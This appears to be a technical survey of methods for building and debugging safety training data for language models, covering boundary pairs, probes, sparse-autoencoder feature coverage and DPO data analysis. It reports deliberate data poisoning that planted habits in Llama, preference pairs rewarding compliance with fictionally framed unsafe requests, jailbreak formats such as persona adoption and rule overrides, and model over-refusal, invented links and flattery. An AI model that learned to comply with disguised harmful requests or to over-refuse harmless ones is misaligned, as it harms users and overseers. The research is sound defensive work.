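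*Teaching Claude Why* itself reports a clear case of poor generalization, the training on similar dilemmas. The advice data were the best of many variants, and leaving out one step in producing them nearly eliminated the benefit. Most data sets may still fail to generalize even though this one did, and its success was shown only on particular tests. Anthropic says it has applied these methods to every model released since Opus 4.5, yet Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

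Results from other experiments are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training models on documents about aligned and misaligned AI between pretraining and post-training. The misaligned documents made behaviour worse in situations close to their content, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on first. The studies used different documents, models and later training, any of which might explain the disagreement.

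Training that targets specific failures can also improve behavior more broadly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents worked directly on public benchmarks, but their best methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits. Selecting a method on several benchmarks at once may make it harder for a narrow trick to succeed.

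Including good explanations in the training data is worth trying, but developers still need a final audit that uses situations nobody has used to choose the data. If researchers compare 20 versions of a data set on the same "unseen" dilemmas and keep the best one, they have partly fitted the data to those dilemmas.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Better answers to harmful prompts do not by themselves tell a model when a prompt is harmless. A boundary pair does this by matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks almost the same:

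- "How can I hide a GPS tracker in someone's car?" The model should refuse.
- "How can I find a GPS tracker that someone hid in my car?" The model should help.

The pair works because the shared words can't predict both answers. Suppose a model notices only the words about trackers and cars, and refuses with probability r whenever it sees them. If the training set contains only the harmful prompt, the loss is −log r, which the model can reduce to zero by always refusing. If it contains both prompts equally often, the average loss is

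−½ log r − ½ log(1 − r)

This is lowest at r = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. To do better, the model has to use the part of the prompt that differs, which here is who is tracking whom.

Even a looser match can help. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones only in general style, yet adding them to the training data almost eliminated over-refusal.

A harmful prompt and its harmless partner should differ as little as possible apart from the harm. If all the harmful prompts are long and all the harmless ones are short, the model can learn to tell them apart by length. The same goes for language, politeness and format, so a translated or fictional harmful request needs a harmless partner in the same language or the same kind of story. For agents, a pair could be the same task, once with the user having permission to change a system and once without. The assistant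 should carry out the task in the first case and stop in the second.

Models trained to reason need harmless examples too, because an early doubt can lead to an unnecessary refusal. *AdvChain* (2025) trains on reasoning that hesitates at first over a harmless prompt and then corrects itself. Its models refused fewer harmless prompts than models with conventional safety training did, both on WildJailbreak and on XSTest, a public test of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Mathematics and coding scores changed by about two points or less. A developer who uses either collection for testing should keep its prompts, and close paraphrases of them, out of the training pairs.

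Some prompts do not fall clearly on either side of the boundary, and a mislabeled pair teaches the model to draw it in the wrong place. Someone who asks how a tracker avoids detection might be looking for one or planning to hide one. If reviewers can't agree on such a prompt, a partial answer that explains how to search a car but not how to defeat the search is usually a better target than a full answer or a refusal.

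## Using a model's internal features to choose and write training examples

Most of the methods described so far depend on someone deciding how training examples should vary, for instance by kind of harm, jailbreak tactic or language. A developer can also look for variation in the model's activations. If a model has learned to represent legal loopholes, for example, the developer can check whether any safety example involves them, even if nobody had listed loopholes as a category.

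*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report from the developers of the Qwen models, explains why this might help. A model's activations reflect concepts that it learned in pretraining, and post-training may have linked only some of them to safe behaviour. That is close to the definition of a coverage gap. But the model may still handle a concept missing from the safety data well if refusals have carried over from other examples.

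### Linear probes

From an activation h, which is a list of numbers, a linear probe estimates the probability that a text has a particular property as

p = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

where w gives each number a weight and b is a constant. Suppose h has only two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For h = (3, 1), w · h + b is 4 and p is 0.98. For h = (0, 1), it is −2 and p is 0.12.

To train a probe for harmful requests, a developer records the activations for prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then adjusts w and b until the estimates match the labels. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) explains that if the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations encode harm linearly.

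A probe can help sort candidate examples. If it detects harm in a request that the model answered anyway, the request probably belongs in the training set, paired with a refusal. DataRx's refusal score works similarly, by comparing an activation with the average activations for refusing and complying.

Researchers also train models on a probe's output instead of using the probe to choose data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that pushes activations towards the desired side of a probe's boundary. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, a new probe could still detect the property that the original probes detected.

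To train a probe, someone has to name a property and label examples of it, so probes can't reveal a kind of harm or format that nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

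ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. Each entry in z is a feature, and the decoder has a direction for each one. Suppose an activation is roughly three times the direction of a "weapons" feature plus the direction of a "question" feature. A good SAE would give these features values of 3 and 1 and leave the rest at zero.

A common training loss is

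loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries, either 50 or 100, and set the others to zero.

SAE features come without labels, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The label is a guess and may be too broad, too narrow or wrong.

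*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier research in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features, so an SAE's features are not a fixed list of what the model has learned.

### Feature coverage

Feature coverage is the share of a chosen set of features, T, that at least one example in a data set D activates:

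coverage(D) = (number of features in T that some example in D activates) ÷ (number of features in T)

If T contains 500 features and a safety set activates 400 of them, the set's coverage is 80%. Developers can use the labels of the other 100 features to choose what kinds of examples to add.

This percentage depends on which features belong to T, how strong an activation has to be to count, and which SAE the developer uses. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained six SAEs on the same layer of a small Qwen model and found between 0 and 1,160 safety features, depending on where in the layer they read the activations and how many features they allowed to be active at once. A set with 90% coverage under one SAE is therefore not necessarily broader than a set with 70% under another.

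The language of the data also affects T. *Qwen-Scope* found features that distinguish toxic from clean text in English and used them to classify text in other languages. The features worked well in Russian and French but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. If a developer chooses T from English data, T may lack features that matter for harmful requests in Amharic.

Coverage also doesn't measure what an example teaches. If the only examples about medicines are refusals, medicines count as covered, but the model may learn to refuse harmless questions about them. Measuring coverage separately for harmful and harmless examples would reveal this problem. *RACC* (2026) proposes counting only harmful test prompts, because harmless ones can't show whether a model refuses harmful requests.

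To build a small set with high coverage, developers usually choose greedily. At each step, they add the prompt that activates the most features not yet covered. Suppose T has six features and there are three prompts to choose from:

| Prompt | Features it activates | Words | Features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 15 | 0.20 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 80 | 0.05 |
| C | 4, 6 | 8 | 0.25 |

Plain greedy selection picks B first because it activates four features. A and C would then each add one feature, so they tie for second. Adding either one brings the coverage to five of the six features, with a total of 95 words for A or 88 for C.

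Per-word greedy selection picks the prompt that adds the most new features per word. It picks C first. A would then add three features in 15 words (0.20 per word), while B would add three in 80 (0.04 per word), so it picks A second. C and A together also cover five features, but in only 23 words.

For a fixed number of prompts, plain greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the prompt with the most new features, always covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many features as the best possible set. Selecting by new features per word has no such guarantee, because it would pick a one-word prompt with one new feature over a 100-word prompt with 99.

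Adjusting for length matters because longer texts tend to activate more features. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between length and the number of active features in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions with answers. Its greedy method goes through the prompts from longest to shortest and keeps any that adds a new feature.

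Llama 2 13B followed every instruction in 26.8% of test prompts after training on 1,000 Alpaca examples selected for feature coverage, compared with 18.3% after training on the 1,000 examples with the longest instructions. With 3,000 examples, choosing the longest instructions did slightly better (30.3% against 29.8%). On a second data set, however, feature selection did clearly better with 3,000 examples (34.8% against 28.3%). Selecting for coverage can therefore improve on selecting for length, but a method that favours long prompts needs to be compared with simply choosing the longest ones.

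### Less is Safer

Li and colleagues built *Less is Safer*, a safety set of 2,400 examples, by combining greedy selection per word with new harmless prompts. They used a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

They first had to decide which features concern safety. For each feature, they compared the share of prompts that activate it in TRIDENT-Edge, the set of disguised harmful requests described earlier, with the share in Alpaca. If these shares are p_safe and p_gen, the feature's score is

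score = log[p_safe ÷ (1 − p_safe)] − log[p_gen ÷ (1 − p_gen)]

A small constant keeps the logarithms finite when a share is zero. Every feature with a positive score counts as a safety feature.

Using logarithms gives rare features higher scores than common ones with the same difference in frequency. Suppose one feature activates on 10% of safety prompts and 1% of general ones, and another on 59% and 50%. Both differ by nine percentage points, but the first scores 2.4 and the second only 0.36. A simple difference would give a rare topic such as biological weapons the same score as a common word that is slightly more frequent in the safety data.

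This rule selects many features that have little to do with safety. It selected 54,390 for TRIDENT-Edge. When Li and colleagues instead had a language model judge these features by their labels, it classified only 7,509 as related to safety. Features for biological weapons and self-harm scored highly, but so did one for pedicures. The researchers accept this and argue that missing a risk is worse than including an irrelevant feature.

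They then chose 1,200 harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge greedily, at each step taking the request with the highest gain per word. One early choice is a 17-word request for ways to escape justice for corporate fraud and exploit legal loopholes. The prompt ranked last is a 212-word description, mostly background, of an algorithm for justifying violent protests.

The other 1,200 examples teach the model not to over-refuse. Li and colleagues used the same method to choose harmless prompts from another public collection, OR-Bench. They then had a language model rewrite each prompt until a guard model flagged it but the language model itself judged it harmless. One rewritten prompt is a question about how to use makeup to hide scratches left by a broken bracelet so that nobody takes them for self-harm. The answers help with the harmless part of each request and decline or warn about anything risky.

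Li and colleagues compare data sets by an F1 score that combines safety with helpfulness:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Recall is the average share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and precision is the average share of harmless requests that it doesn't refuse. *Less is Safer* gave Llama 3.1 8B a recall of 95.62% and a precision of 72.27%, so its F1 is 82.32. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, the over-refusal rate and F1 for each model.

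| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen3.5 9B: unsafe | Qwen3.5 9B: over-refusal | Qwen3.5 9B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is Safer*, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.32 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.09 |
| *WildJailbreak*, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.38 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.67 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 64.34 | 5.1% | 35.4% | 76.91 |

The small *Less is Safer* set beat all of *WildJailbreak* on both models with less than 1% as much data. But this doesn't show that choosing examples by feature caused the improvement, because the set also contains new harmless prompts designed to prevent over-refusal. The random TRIDENT-Edge sample led to fewer unsafe answers than *Less is Safer* did, but it scored lower on F1 because it contains no harmless prompts.

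Another result suggests that the harmless half of the training data matters more than how the examples are selected. Li and colleagues also trained Llama on 2,400 selected harmful requests with no harmless prompts. Unsafe answers fell to 2.1%, barely below the 2.3% for the random sample, while over-refusal rose from 52.0% to 56.5%. F1 was 60.26, lower than the random sample's.

The harmless half also affected how the model responded to jailbreaks. About 65% of the example answers in that half end with a hope that the reply helps. The model trained on both halves ended 20% of its safe answers to one set of jailbreaks this way, while the model trained only on harmful requests never did.

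### A cleaner test of feature selection

Li and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, with no harmless prompts added. The methods were random choice, clustering by embedding, choosing for the lowest possible feature coverage, plain greedy choice, and greedy choice per word. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B on six test sets, with a simple average in the last column.

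| Selection | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | Jailbreak Distillation | S-Eval plain | SALAD-Bench plain | HarmEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.34% | 19.68% | 21.29% | 8.02% | 3.49% | 1.73% | 13.09% |
| Clustering | 24.41% | 17.76% | 19.35% | 7.46% | 2.70% | 1.64% | 12.22% |
| Lowest coverage | 26.36% | 21.76% | 20.00% | 6.82% | 2.27% | 2.00% | 13.20% |
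| Greedy | 16.91% | 11.78% | 17.42% | 9.25% | 4.41% | 5.82% | 10.93% |
| Greedy per word | 17.31% | 10.02% | 16.77% | 6.35% | 2.23% | 0.55% | 8.87% |

Greedy choice per word had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on five of the six sets. On the S-Eval jailbreaks, its rate was 17.31%, compared with 24.34% for random choice and 24.41% for clustering. Plain greedy choice also did well on jailbreaks but was worse than random on all three sets in the plain and HarmEval columns, as you might expect if it had chosen mostly long, elaborate prompts.

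One greedy method tends to pick long prompts and the other short ones, yet both reduced unsafe answers to jailbreaks, which is some evidence that coverage helps apart from any effect of length. A comparison with a set of the shortest prompts would have shown how much of the advantage of choosing per word comes from brevity.

The results for the lowest coverage are harder to reconcile with that explanation. If coverage drives safety, deliberately avoiding it should do worse than choosing examples at random. Instead, it did better on three of the six sets and about the same on average. Li and colleagues call this a bad result and treat it as support for their method, but it is bad only compared with the greedy methods. Coverage may help only above a certain level, or the greedy methods may pick examples that are useful for some other reason.

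The comparison also omits over-refusal, which the selected examples raised in the experiment with 2,400 harmful requests.

Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs or margins of error for any of these comparisons. They also trained more lightly than in their main experiments, using settings that they say clearly highlight "the differences in the data". When they used the main settings and twice as many examples, training on a random sample of TRIDENT-Core resulted in unsafe answers to 9.96% of the S-Eval jailbreaks, a lower rate than for any method in the table. Careful selection may therefore matter most when training is brief.

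Changing the SAE gives a rough idea of how stable the results are. Li and colleagues trained the original SAE further on a mix of safety and general text, then used it to rebuild the data set. The new version shared 914 of its 2,400 examples with the old one. Training on it gave an F1 of 87.97 on Qwen3.5, slightly higher than before, but 79.39 on Llama, almost the same as training on all of *WildJailbreak*. On Llama, changing the SAE therefore removed roughly all of the original data set's advantage over *WildJailbreak*.

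The new SAE had features for jailbreak formats, such as instructions to adopt a persona or override earlier rules. On Qwen3.5, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.2% to 18.5% on the S-Eval jailbreaks but rose from 2.6% to 5.2% on Jailbreak Distillation. An SAE trained on ordinary text may lack features for the unusual formats that safety data most need to cover. But the new SAE's training text included prompts from the test sets, so its features may suit those tests particularly well.

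Li and colleagues also tried using only the features that a language model had judged relevant based on the features' labels. Unsafe answers hardly changed, but over-refusal rose, which lowered F1 to 74.41 on Llama and 85.88 on Qwen3.5. The labels were therefore a worse guide to choosing harmless examples than the simple comparison of frequencies.

### Writing examples for missing features

Selection can only use prompts that already exist. *Qwen-Scope* describes a way to write new ones for features that the safety data never activate. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an SAE with about 65,000 features for one of its layers, and *WildJailbreak* as the source of existing safety data. The process has six steps:

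1. Run a varied sample of the safety data through the model and record every feature that at least one example activates.
2. Have a language model read each feature's label and score how useful the feature would be for safety training. Features above a threshold become targets.
3. Give priority to targets that no example in the sample activates.
4. Turn each target's label into a plain request, then rewrite the request in several jailbreak styles.
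5. Decide whether each prompt is harmful, and write a refusal or a helpful answer accordingly.
6. Run the new prompts through the model and keep only those that activate their target feature.

Suppose the label is "ways to hide income". The fourth step might produce a plain question about hiding earnings from the tax office and a version set in a novel. If the novel version doesn't activate the feature, the last step discards it.

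This check catches prompts that have drifted off topic, but it could also remove useful ones. Some jailbreaks may work because disguising the request keeps the model from recognising the harmful concept. Such prompts would not activate the target feature, so the check would discard examples that are especially useful for training. Testing the model on the rejected prompts would show how often this happens.

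The new examples activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of safety examples written without targets missed a substantial share of them, as did examples drawn from *WildJailbreak*. The high figure is partly a result of the method, because the last step keeps only examples that activate their target.

A better test is whether the examples improve the model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Alpaca examples plus different sets of safety data, then tested the resulting models on harmful and harmless prompts from *WildJailbreak*.

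| Safety data | Attack success | Over-refusal | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 from *WildJailbreak* | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 from *WildJailbreak* | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 from *WildJailbreak*, 4,000 written without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 from *WildJailbreak*, 4,000 written for features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

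With the same amount of data, writing examples for particular features raised safety accuracy from 72.00% to 77.75%, close to the result for 120,000 ordinary examples. But attack success went up, from 20.0% to 24.0%. Safety accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts that the model resists and the share of harmless prompts that it answers:

- Without targets: (80.0 + 64.0) ÷ 2 = 72.00
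- For features: (76.0 + 79.5) ÷ 2 = 77.75

The average rose by 5.75 points. The fall in over-refusal raised it by 7.75 points and the change in attack success lowered it by 2.00, so the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts and is not evidence of better resistance to jailbreaks. The lower over-refusal is still valuable, and the model also scored higher on following instructions (53.2% against 49.0%) and school mathematics (77.0% against 74.5%).

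The four-point increase in attack success may be noise. All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. If so, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models is about eight or nine points, which is larger than the increase in attack success but smaller than the 15.5-point fall in over-refusal.

It is unclear why over-refusal fell so much. The researchers balanced harmful and harmless examples in training, so their numbers probably don't explain the drop. The harmless examples written for features may lie closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and so teach the model more about where that boundary is. Swapping only the harmless examples between the two data sets would test this.

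The test prompts came from the same collection as the existing safety data, and the researchers wrote the new examples using that collection's method. In earlier experiments with *WildJailbreak*, attacks succeeded much more often when the jailbreaks came from another source, so a developer would need to test the model on such jailbreaks before concluding that the new examples had closed a gap.

Sampling the model's answers to the new prompts before training would also help. If the model already refuses a harmful request in all its versions, the missing feature isn't a coverage gap, and the developer can focus elsewhere. *Qwen-Scope* treats coverage as a proxy and says that coverage doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

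### FAC Synthesis

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method called FAC (feature activation coverage) Synthesis. The method starts from a large reference set of texts that represent the task, rather than scoring every SAE feature for usefulness. It then targets the task-related features that appear in the reference set but not in the data set to be improved.

They argue for this with a bound on the distance between the task's distribution P and the training data's distribution Q:

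distance(P, Q) ≤ √{½ [KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) + ε]}

P_Z and Q_Z are the distributions of SAE features in the two sets, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε covers differences that the features don't capture. If a feature occurs in the reference set but never in the training data, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Adding one training example with that feature can fix this. But the bound is small only if the features also occur about as often in both sets, which coverage doesn't measure.

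To write an example for a missing feature, FAC Synthesis generates several texts from the feature's label. It picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then gives both to the generator as a guide. This produced higher coverage than using the label alone.

The strongest evidence that coverage helps comes from toxicity detection, in which a model judges whether a user's query is harmful. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the score on this task. Data sets with higher coverage may also be better in other ways, so the researchers then kept the number of new examples at 200 and increased the share of missing features covered from 30% to 100%. The score rose at every step. Writing more examples for each feature also helped, but with diminishing returns.

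The full method scored 62.6% on toxicity detection, compared with 58.8% for the next best way of generating data and 39.0% for the untrained baseline. The first two scores overlap within their reported spreads of about four points each, so the method's lead over the next best is less certain than its gain over the baseline.

Toxicity detection is closer to what a guard model does than to refusal. The other three tasks were reward modelling, instruction following, and steering a model's behaviour through its activations. None of the four tested jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether higher coverage makes a chat model refuse disguised requests more reliably.

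A single set of examples, written for features missing in Llama 3.1 8B, also raised Mistral 7B's score from 27.7% to 47.2% and Qwen2 7B's from 51.4% to 68.2%. *Less is Safer* also used a Llama SAE in its work on Qwen3.5. This helps developers who have no SAE for their own model, and it suggests that the features act mainly as a good description of the text. A developer still has to look at a particular model's answers to find its gaps, which may differ from those of a model with the same safety training.

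### Feature selection for other tasks

Methods for selecting mathematics problems take more account of what a model can already do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, chose problems for reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers. They grouped SAE features into 256 clusters, such as geometry or divisor counting, and sampled eight answers to each problem. If s of the eight are correct, the problem's training value is

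r = (s + 1)(9 − s) ÷ 110

One weight is highest, at 0.23, when the model solves a problem half the time. It falls to 0.08 when the model always succeeds or always fails, because this form of reinforcement learning relies on differences between the model's own answers. A second weight favours problems that the model often gets wrong. The method then selects problems greedily to cover different clusters.

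Qwen3-4B averaged 67.0% across six mathematics tests when trained on the selected fifth of the data, compared with 56.2% for a random fifth and 63.1% for the best competing method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage over random selection was only half a point. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On Qwen3-4B, replacing the SAE clusters with compressed gradients lowered performance by 4.5 points, while dropping the training value r lowered it by 19.1. Knowing what the model could learn from mattered more than having interpretable features. A safety method could combine the two by choosing requests that cover many features and the model sometimes answers. With supervised fine-tuning, requests the model always answers would also be useful, since the developer supplies the refusal.

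Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, test whether features affect performance before using them to choose training data. They find features that are active in most examples of a task, amplify each one inside the model, and keep those that improve its answers. They then select the training examples that activate these features most strongly. Gemma 2 2B solved 37.8% of test problems within eight attempts when trained on the selected half of the mathematics data, compared with 29.2% for a random half and 32.2% for all the data. The differences were smaller for Qwen3 8B, which solved 61.1%, 58.7% and 60.8%, respectively.

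Amplifying features would be a useful addition to safety methods, because ordinary coverage counts a feature whether or not it influences refusals. But selecting the examples that activate those features most strongly could backfire, because they might be requests that the model already recognises and refuses. The DataRx experiments found that requests the model had answered unsafely were more useful for training.

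SAE features can also help clean the preference pairs used for DPO and reward model training. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features in a reward model that respond very differently to the preferred and rejected answers, has GPT-4o judge which of them concern safety, and uses the safety-related ones to find noisy pairs. A developer could apply the same check to newly written safety examples, since a pair with reversed labels trains the model to prefer the harmful answer.

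## Tracing unwanted behaviour back to training examples

Training data can cause unwanted behaviour as well as fail to prevent it. The safety score of the Allen Institute's 32B Olmo model fell during DPO, so something in that stage weakened the model's refusals. The DPO preference data contain about 260,000 pairs of answers, too many for anyone to find the cause by reading them.

Comparing the model before and after a training stage helps a developer decide where to look. If the model refused a request before the stage and answers it afterwards, the stage's data probably contain examples that caused the change. If it answered the request both times, the developer should look at an earlier stage or add the missing examples.

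### Predicting what preference data will teach

DPO can strengthen anything that is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, whether or not the developer wanted to reward it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use SAE features to predict these effects before training. They work with Dolci, the preference set behind the Olmo models, in five steps:

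1. Run both answers in each pair through the model and record which features they activate.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, such as those for refusing. This gave 814 groups.
3. Group the pairs by the features that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer is preferred. This gave 512 groups.
4. For each combination of the two, measure how much more often the features appear in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for all the other pairs.
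5. Keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data, and have a language model label the groups.

Suppose a group has ten refusal features. In one pair, one of these features is active only in the preferred answer and four are active only in the rejected answer, so the pair scores (1 − 4) ÷ 10 = −0.3. If pairs about weapons average −0.3 and all other pairs average 0.1, the difference is −0.4, so training should make the model refuse less often when the subject is weapons. Subtracting the other pairs' average matters because preferred answers may be longer, which would make most features more common in them.

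To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. A second version of the analysis groups the data by prompt, for example to find what kinds of response are rewarded when a user brings up physics. Its R² was lower, at 0.58, probably because many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data and have little effect on training.

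The method predicted behaviour on familiar prompts well, with an R² of 0.9, but this result covers only one model and one data set. Because the test prompts came from Dolci itself, the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on OOD inputs.

The analysis did find a safety problem that also appeared on outside tests. Some pairs in Dolci reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own summary of the research, many of these requests use a fictional setting. In one pair, the user asks for help buying drugs in an invented world without ethics. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, a model refused to describe an illegal gun modification for a thriller, but after DPO it tried to help.

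Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for designing models, so it has an interest in favourable results. But Dolci is public, so other researchers can check the examples.

### Four ways to limit what a model learns

Once a developer knows which behaviour the data reward, there are several ways to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues relate them through a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible model is

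π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp[r(x,y) ÷ β]

If the reward is a sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part, such as accuracy plus flattery, the model moves towards both. Each remedy tries to cancel the unwanted part:

- **Filtering** removes examples that reward the behaviour, or only the tokens that express it.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
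- **Steering during training** adds a direction for the behaviour to the model's activations, then removes it after training.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the behaviour from the reward.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. When this works, it leaves the model less to learn, because the gradient, 1 − p, shrinks as a token's probability p rises. Suppose a flattering opening has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.6 after an instruction to flatter the user. The instruction reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.4, and the model can associate the flattery with the instruction instead of learning to flatter everyone.

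Steering uses the same idea but doesn't require a written instruction. The added direction already makes the behaviour more likely, so producing it requires less change to the model's weights during training.

For reward shaping, Bhalla and colleagues score how strongly each answer's activations point in a refusal direction. They find this direction by subtracting the model's average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. If g is the preferred answer's refusal score minus the rejected answer's, the DPO loss becomes

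loss = −log σ(βΔ − λg)

Here σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ), Δ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the preferred answer, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A pair's influence on training is proportional to its weight, 1 − σ(βΔ − λg). Δ starts at zero, so without shaping every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With λ = 2, a pair that rewards compliance and has g = −1 starts with a weight of 0.12, while a pair that rewards refusal and has g = 1 starts with 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore both protect and strengthen refusals, whereas filtering can only stop the data from weakening them.

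### The poisoning test

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the remedies on faults they had added to the data themselves. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs to teach Llama 3.1 8B one of five habits: mentioning goblins, excessive cheerfulness, avoiding any position on contested questions, stiff formality or overconfidence. The training worked, and the model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers on one set of tests.

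All four remedies substantially reduced the habits overall. Filtering individual tokens worked less reliably for broad habits such as overconfidence, which isn't tied to particular words as the goblin habit is.

Goodfire presents the goblin test as evidence that the method can both find and fix a known fault. The test is better evidence for fixing than for finding, because the researchers already knew the habits and derived each habit's direction from answers written to show that habit.

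### Results for safety

The main safety experiment used four models. Three were trained on Dolci, and the fourth, Tulu 3 70B, on an earlier Allen Institute set of 337,000 pairs. To filter the data, Bhalla and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much more the rejected answer looked like a refusal than the preferred answer did, then removed the top 5%. Each cell in the table gives the average rate of harmful answers across several safety tests, followed by the share of harmless *WildJailbreak* prompts that the model refused.

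| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7% / 11.2% | 12.0% / 10.4% | 9.0% / 10.0% | 7.4% / 11.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% / 1.2% | 13.2% / 2.0% | 14.3% / 0.0% | 19.7% / 2.4% |
| DPO with filtering | 15.6% / 4.0% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 6.0% |
| DPO with steering | 5.9% / 18.0% | 9.4% / 8.4% | 11.6% / 0.4% | 17.9% / 1.6% |
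| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% / 15.6% | 1.4% / 19.6% | 3.4% / 3.6% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

Ordinary DPO made all four models less safe, but it also nearly eliminated their over-refusal. Reward shaping gave the lowest rates of harmful answers, but three of the models refused between 14% and 20% of the harmless prompts. Filtering was a better compromise because it reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal on every model compared with SFT alone, although the change in harmful answers on Llama was negligible. It also kept most of DPO's benefit for general ability. Average scores on 17 reasoning tests stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO's with either filtering or reward shaping.

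Filtering still led to more over-refusal than ordinary DPO, probably because the filter uses only the answers. A pair that ranks compliance above refusal is harmful if the request is dangerous but useful if the request is harmless, and the filter removes both kinds. Checking whether each request is harmful before removing its pair might avoid some of this over-refusal.

For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, which may slightly overstate how well the remedies work. The filtering and reward-shaping results for the two larger models are more convincing because each comes from a single setting. However, the experiment doesn't show that the repair needs SAE features. The features helped reveal the problem, but the filter used a single refusal direction, and a program that recognises refusals from their text might have found many of the same pairs.

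The table omits inoculation prompting because Bhalla and colleagues could not get consistent improvements from it, and often got none. The version of steering in the table makes refusing harder while the model trains on some preferred answers, in the hope that it will compensate by learning to refuse more strongly, but this seems to have made the refusal direction less effective. Another version, which intervenes on the rejected answers to reduce how much the model unlearns refusals, cut harmful answers on Tulu from 17.9% to 8.8%.

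### Behaviours that were hard to remove

The remedies did much worse on narrow behaviours that the analysis had found in Dolci. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B invented many more web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. It also praised users who sent physics questions full of nonsense equations. The table gives the results for 100 prompts of each kind.

| Behaviour | SFT only | Ordinary DPO | Best remedy |
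|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The best remedy reversed about 15% of the increase in invented links and 44% of the increase in praise. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

The best remedy for the invented links was to remove all 9,732 pairs that a text search had flagged for links in the preferred answer. The model still invented 354 links, so it must have learned the habit partly from other examples, perhaps ones that reward an authoritative style. In such cases, there may be no small set of examples responsible for the behaviour.

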